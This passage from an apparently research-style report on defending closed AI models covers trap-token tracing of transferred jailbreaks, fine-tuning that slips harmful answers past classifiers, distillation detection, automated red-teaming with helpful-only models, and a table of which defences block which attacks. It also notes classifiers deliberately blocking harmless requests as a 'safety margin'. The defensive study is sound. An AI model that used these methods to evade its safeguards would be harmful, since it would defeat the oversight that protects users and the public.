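Unlike Cai and colleagues, Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. When the attacker knew every trap token and avoided them, the traces almost disappeared, but the attack never succeeded, even with a much longer search. These tests used only GCG on Qwen2.5 7B, where GCG succeeded just 28% of the time without any defence. Two of the other attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the same undefended model, so they would be a harder test.

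A company that runs a public model could help guard against attacks prepared on a copy by adding Snare to its private version. In one transfer test, prompts prepared on the public versions stopped working entirely on the Snare versions. A developer could also build Snare into an open model before release, so that prompts prepared on it would carry traces when they reached a closed model.

The evidence for the second use is weaker. Du and colleagues tested prompts prepared on the Snare models against three closed models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini) and compared them with prompts prepared on the ordinary versions. The average success rate fell from 15.0% to 10.7% for prompts from Llama, stayed at 10.3% for Qwen, and rose from 2.0% to 3.7% for Vicuna. Only the prompts from Qwen and Vicuna were traceable. An attacker could also avoid the traps by preparing prompts on any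 other open model.

### Limiting fine-tuning and bulk use

A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model lets them change the weights it is trying to protect. FAR.AI says a simple filter would have stopped its own fine-tuning attacks, but *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that fine-tuning can get harmful answers past Anthropic's classifiers without making the model much less capable. Companies therefore need to limit who can fine-tune their strongest models. They should also test each tuned model rather than only inspect its training data, because even harmless examples can weaken refusals.

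Identity checks make it harder to open the many fraudulent accounts that distillation campaigns use. They also burden honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. An attacker with a real job in a relevant field would still pass the checks, which can't establish what a customer will do with the answers.

In 2026, Anthropic reported large gains in detecting bulk collection. Such detection works best against large campaigns, and an attacker who needs only a few thousand permitted answers is harder to spot. The attacker's questions may be identical to a chemistry student's, and a classifier can use only the text and what the company knows about the account.

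Companies can choose to block more requests, including some that are harmless or low-risk. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models. In biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model while working on a more precise one. The filters on the later Fable 5.1 make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

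### Using a helpful-only model for defence

A developer can make its own corrupted copy before anyone else does. It already has helpful-only models, which it can use for defense in the same ways an attacker uses an unlocked model. These models can write jailbreaks without refusing and produce harmful questions and answers to train a filter. Testers can also compare a jailbroken model's answers with the unguarded answers from a helpful-only model, to judge whether the jailbreak drew out useful information or merely avoided a refusal.

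The developer can then have the helpful-only model attack the guarded one, collect the prompts that succeed, train the filter on them, and repeat. It can do this before release, with full access to the target's weights and filters.

Automated searches inside a company can be productive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with its bug bounties, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks that got past its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the participants could find together. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, and the comparison covers only one kind of weapon.

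The developer of a closed model can look for attacks using a helpful-only model as capable as the target, while the best open model an outsider can unlock is usually a few months behind. Based on Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve, the developer should therefore find attacks that outsiders can't yet find. The developer also knows exactly what the filter does.

Those advantages shrink with time. Outsiders' models improve after release, and an attacker needs only one method that works, while the developer has to anticipate many. The developer can keep up by attacking its older services with its newest helpful-only model and updating their filters. Helpful-only models probably favour the defender of a closed service as long as the developer keeps testing, but much less so once the weights are public, because nobody can update the copies that attackers hold. Anyone who stole a helpful-only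 model would get the developer's full capability with no refusals to remove, so the developer has to guard it at least as carefully as the product.

### Which defences block which attacks

The table shows how far each defence should reduce each attack on a closed service. "Partly" means anything from a modest reduction to a large one, where determined attackers can still succeed. The entries for transferred prompts are based mainly on experiments, while many of the others are inferred from how the attack works. A company that trains on outside data needs separate checks for hidden traits, because none of these defences examines that data.

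| Attack | External filters | No token probabilities | PGP-Guard | Draft-model screening | Snare | Fine-tuning limits | Identity and bulk checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts prepared on a copy | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Little |
| Persuasion by an unlocked model | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | No | Partly |
| Steering with token probabilities | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Partly |
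| Unlocking through a fine-tuning service | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Recovering training data | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Hidden traits in training data | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training on permitted answers | Little | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
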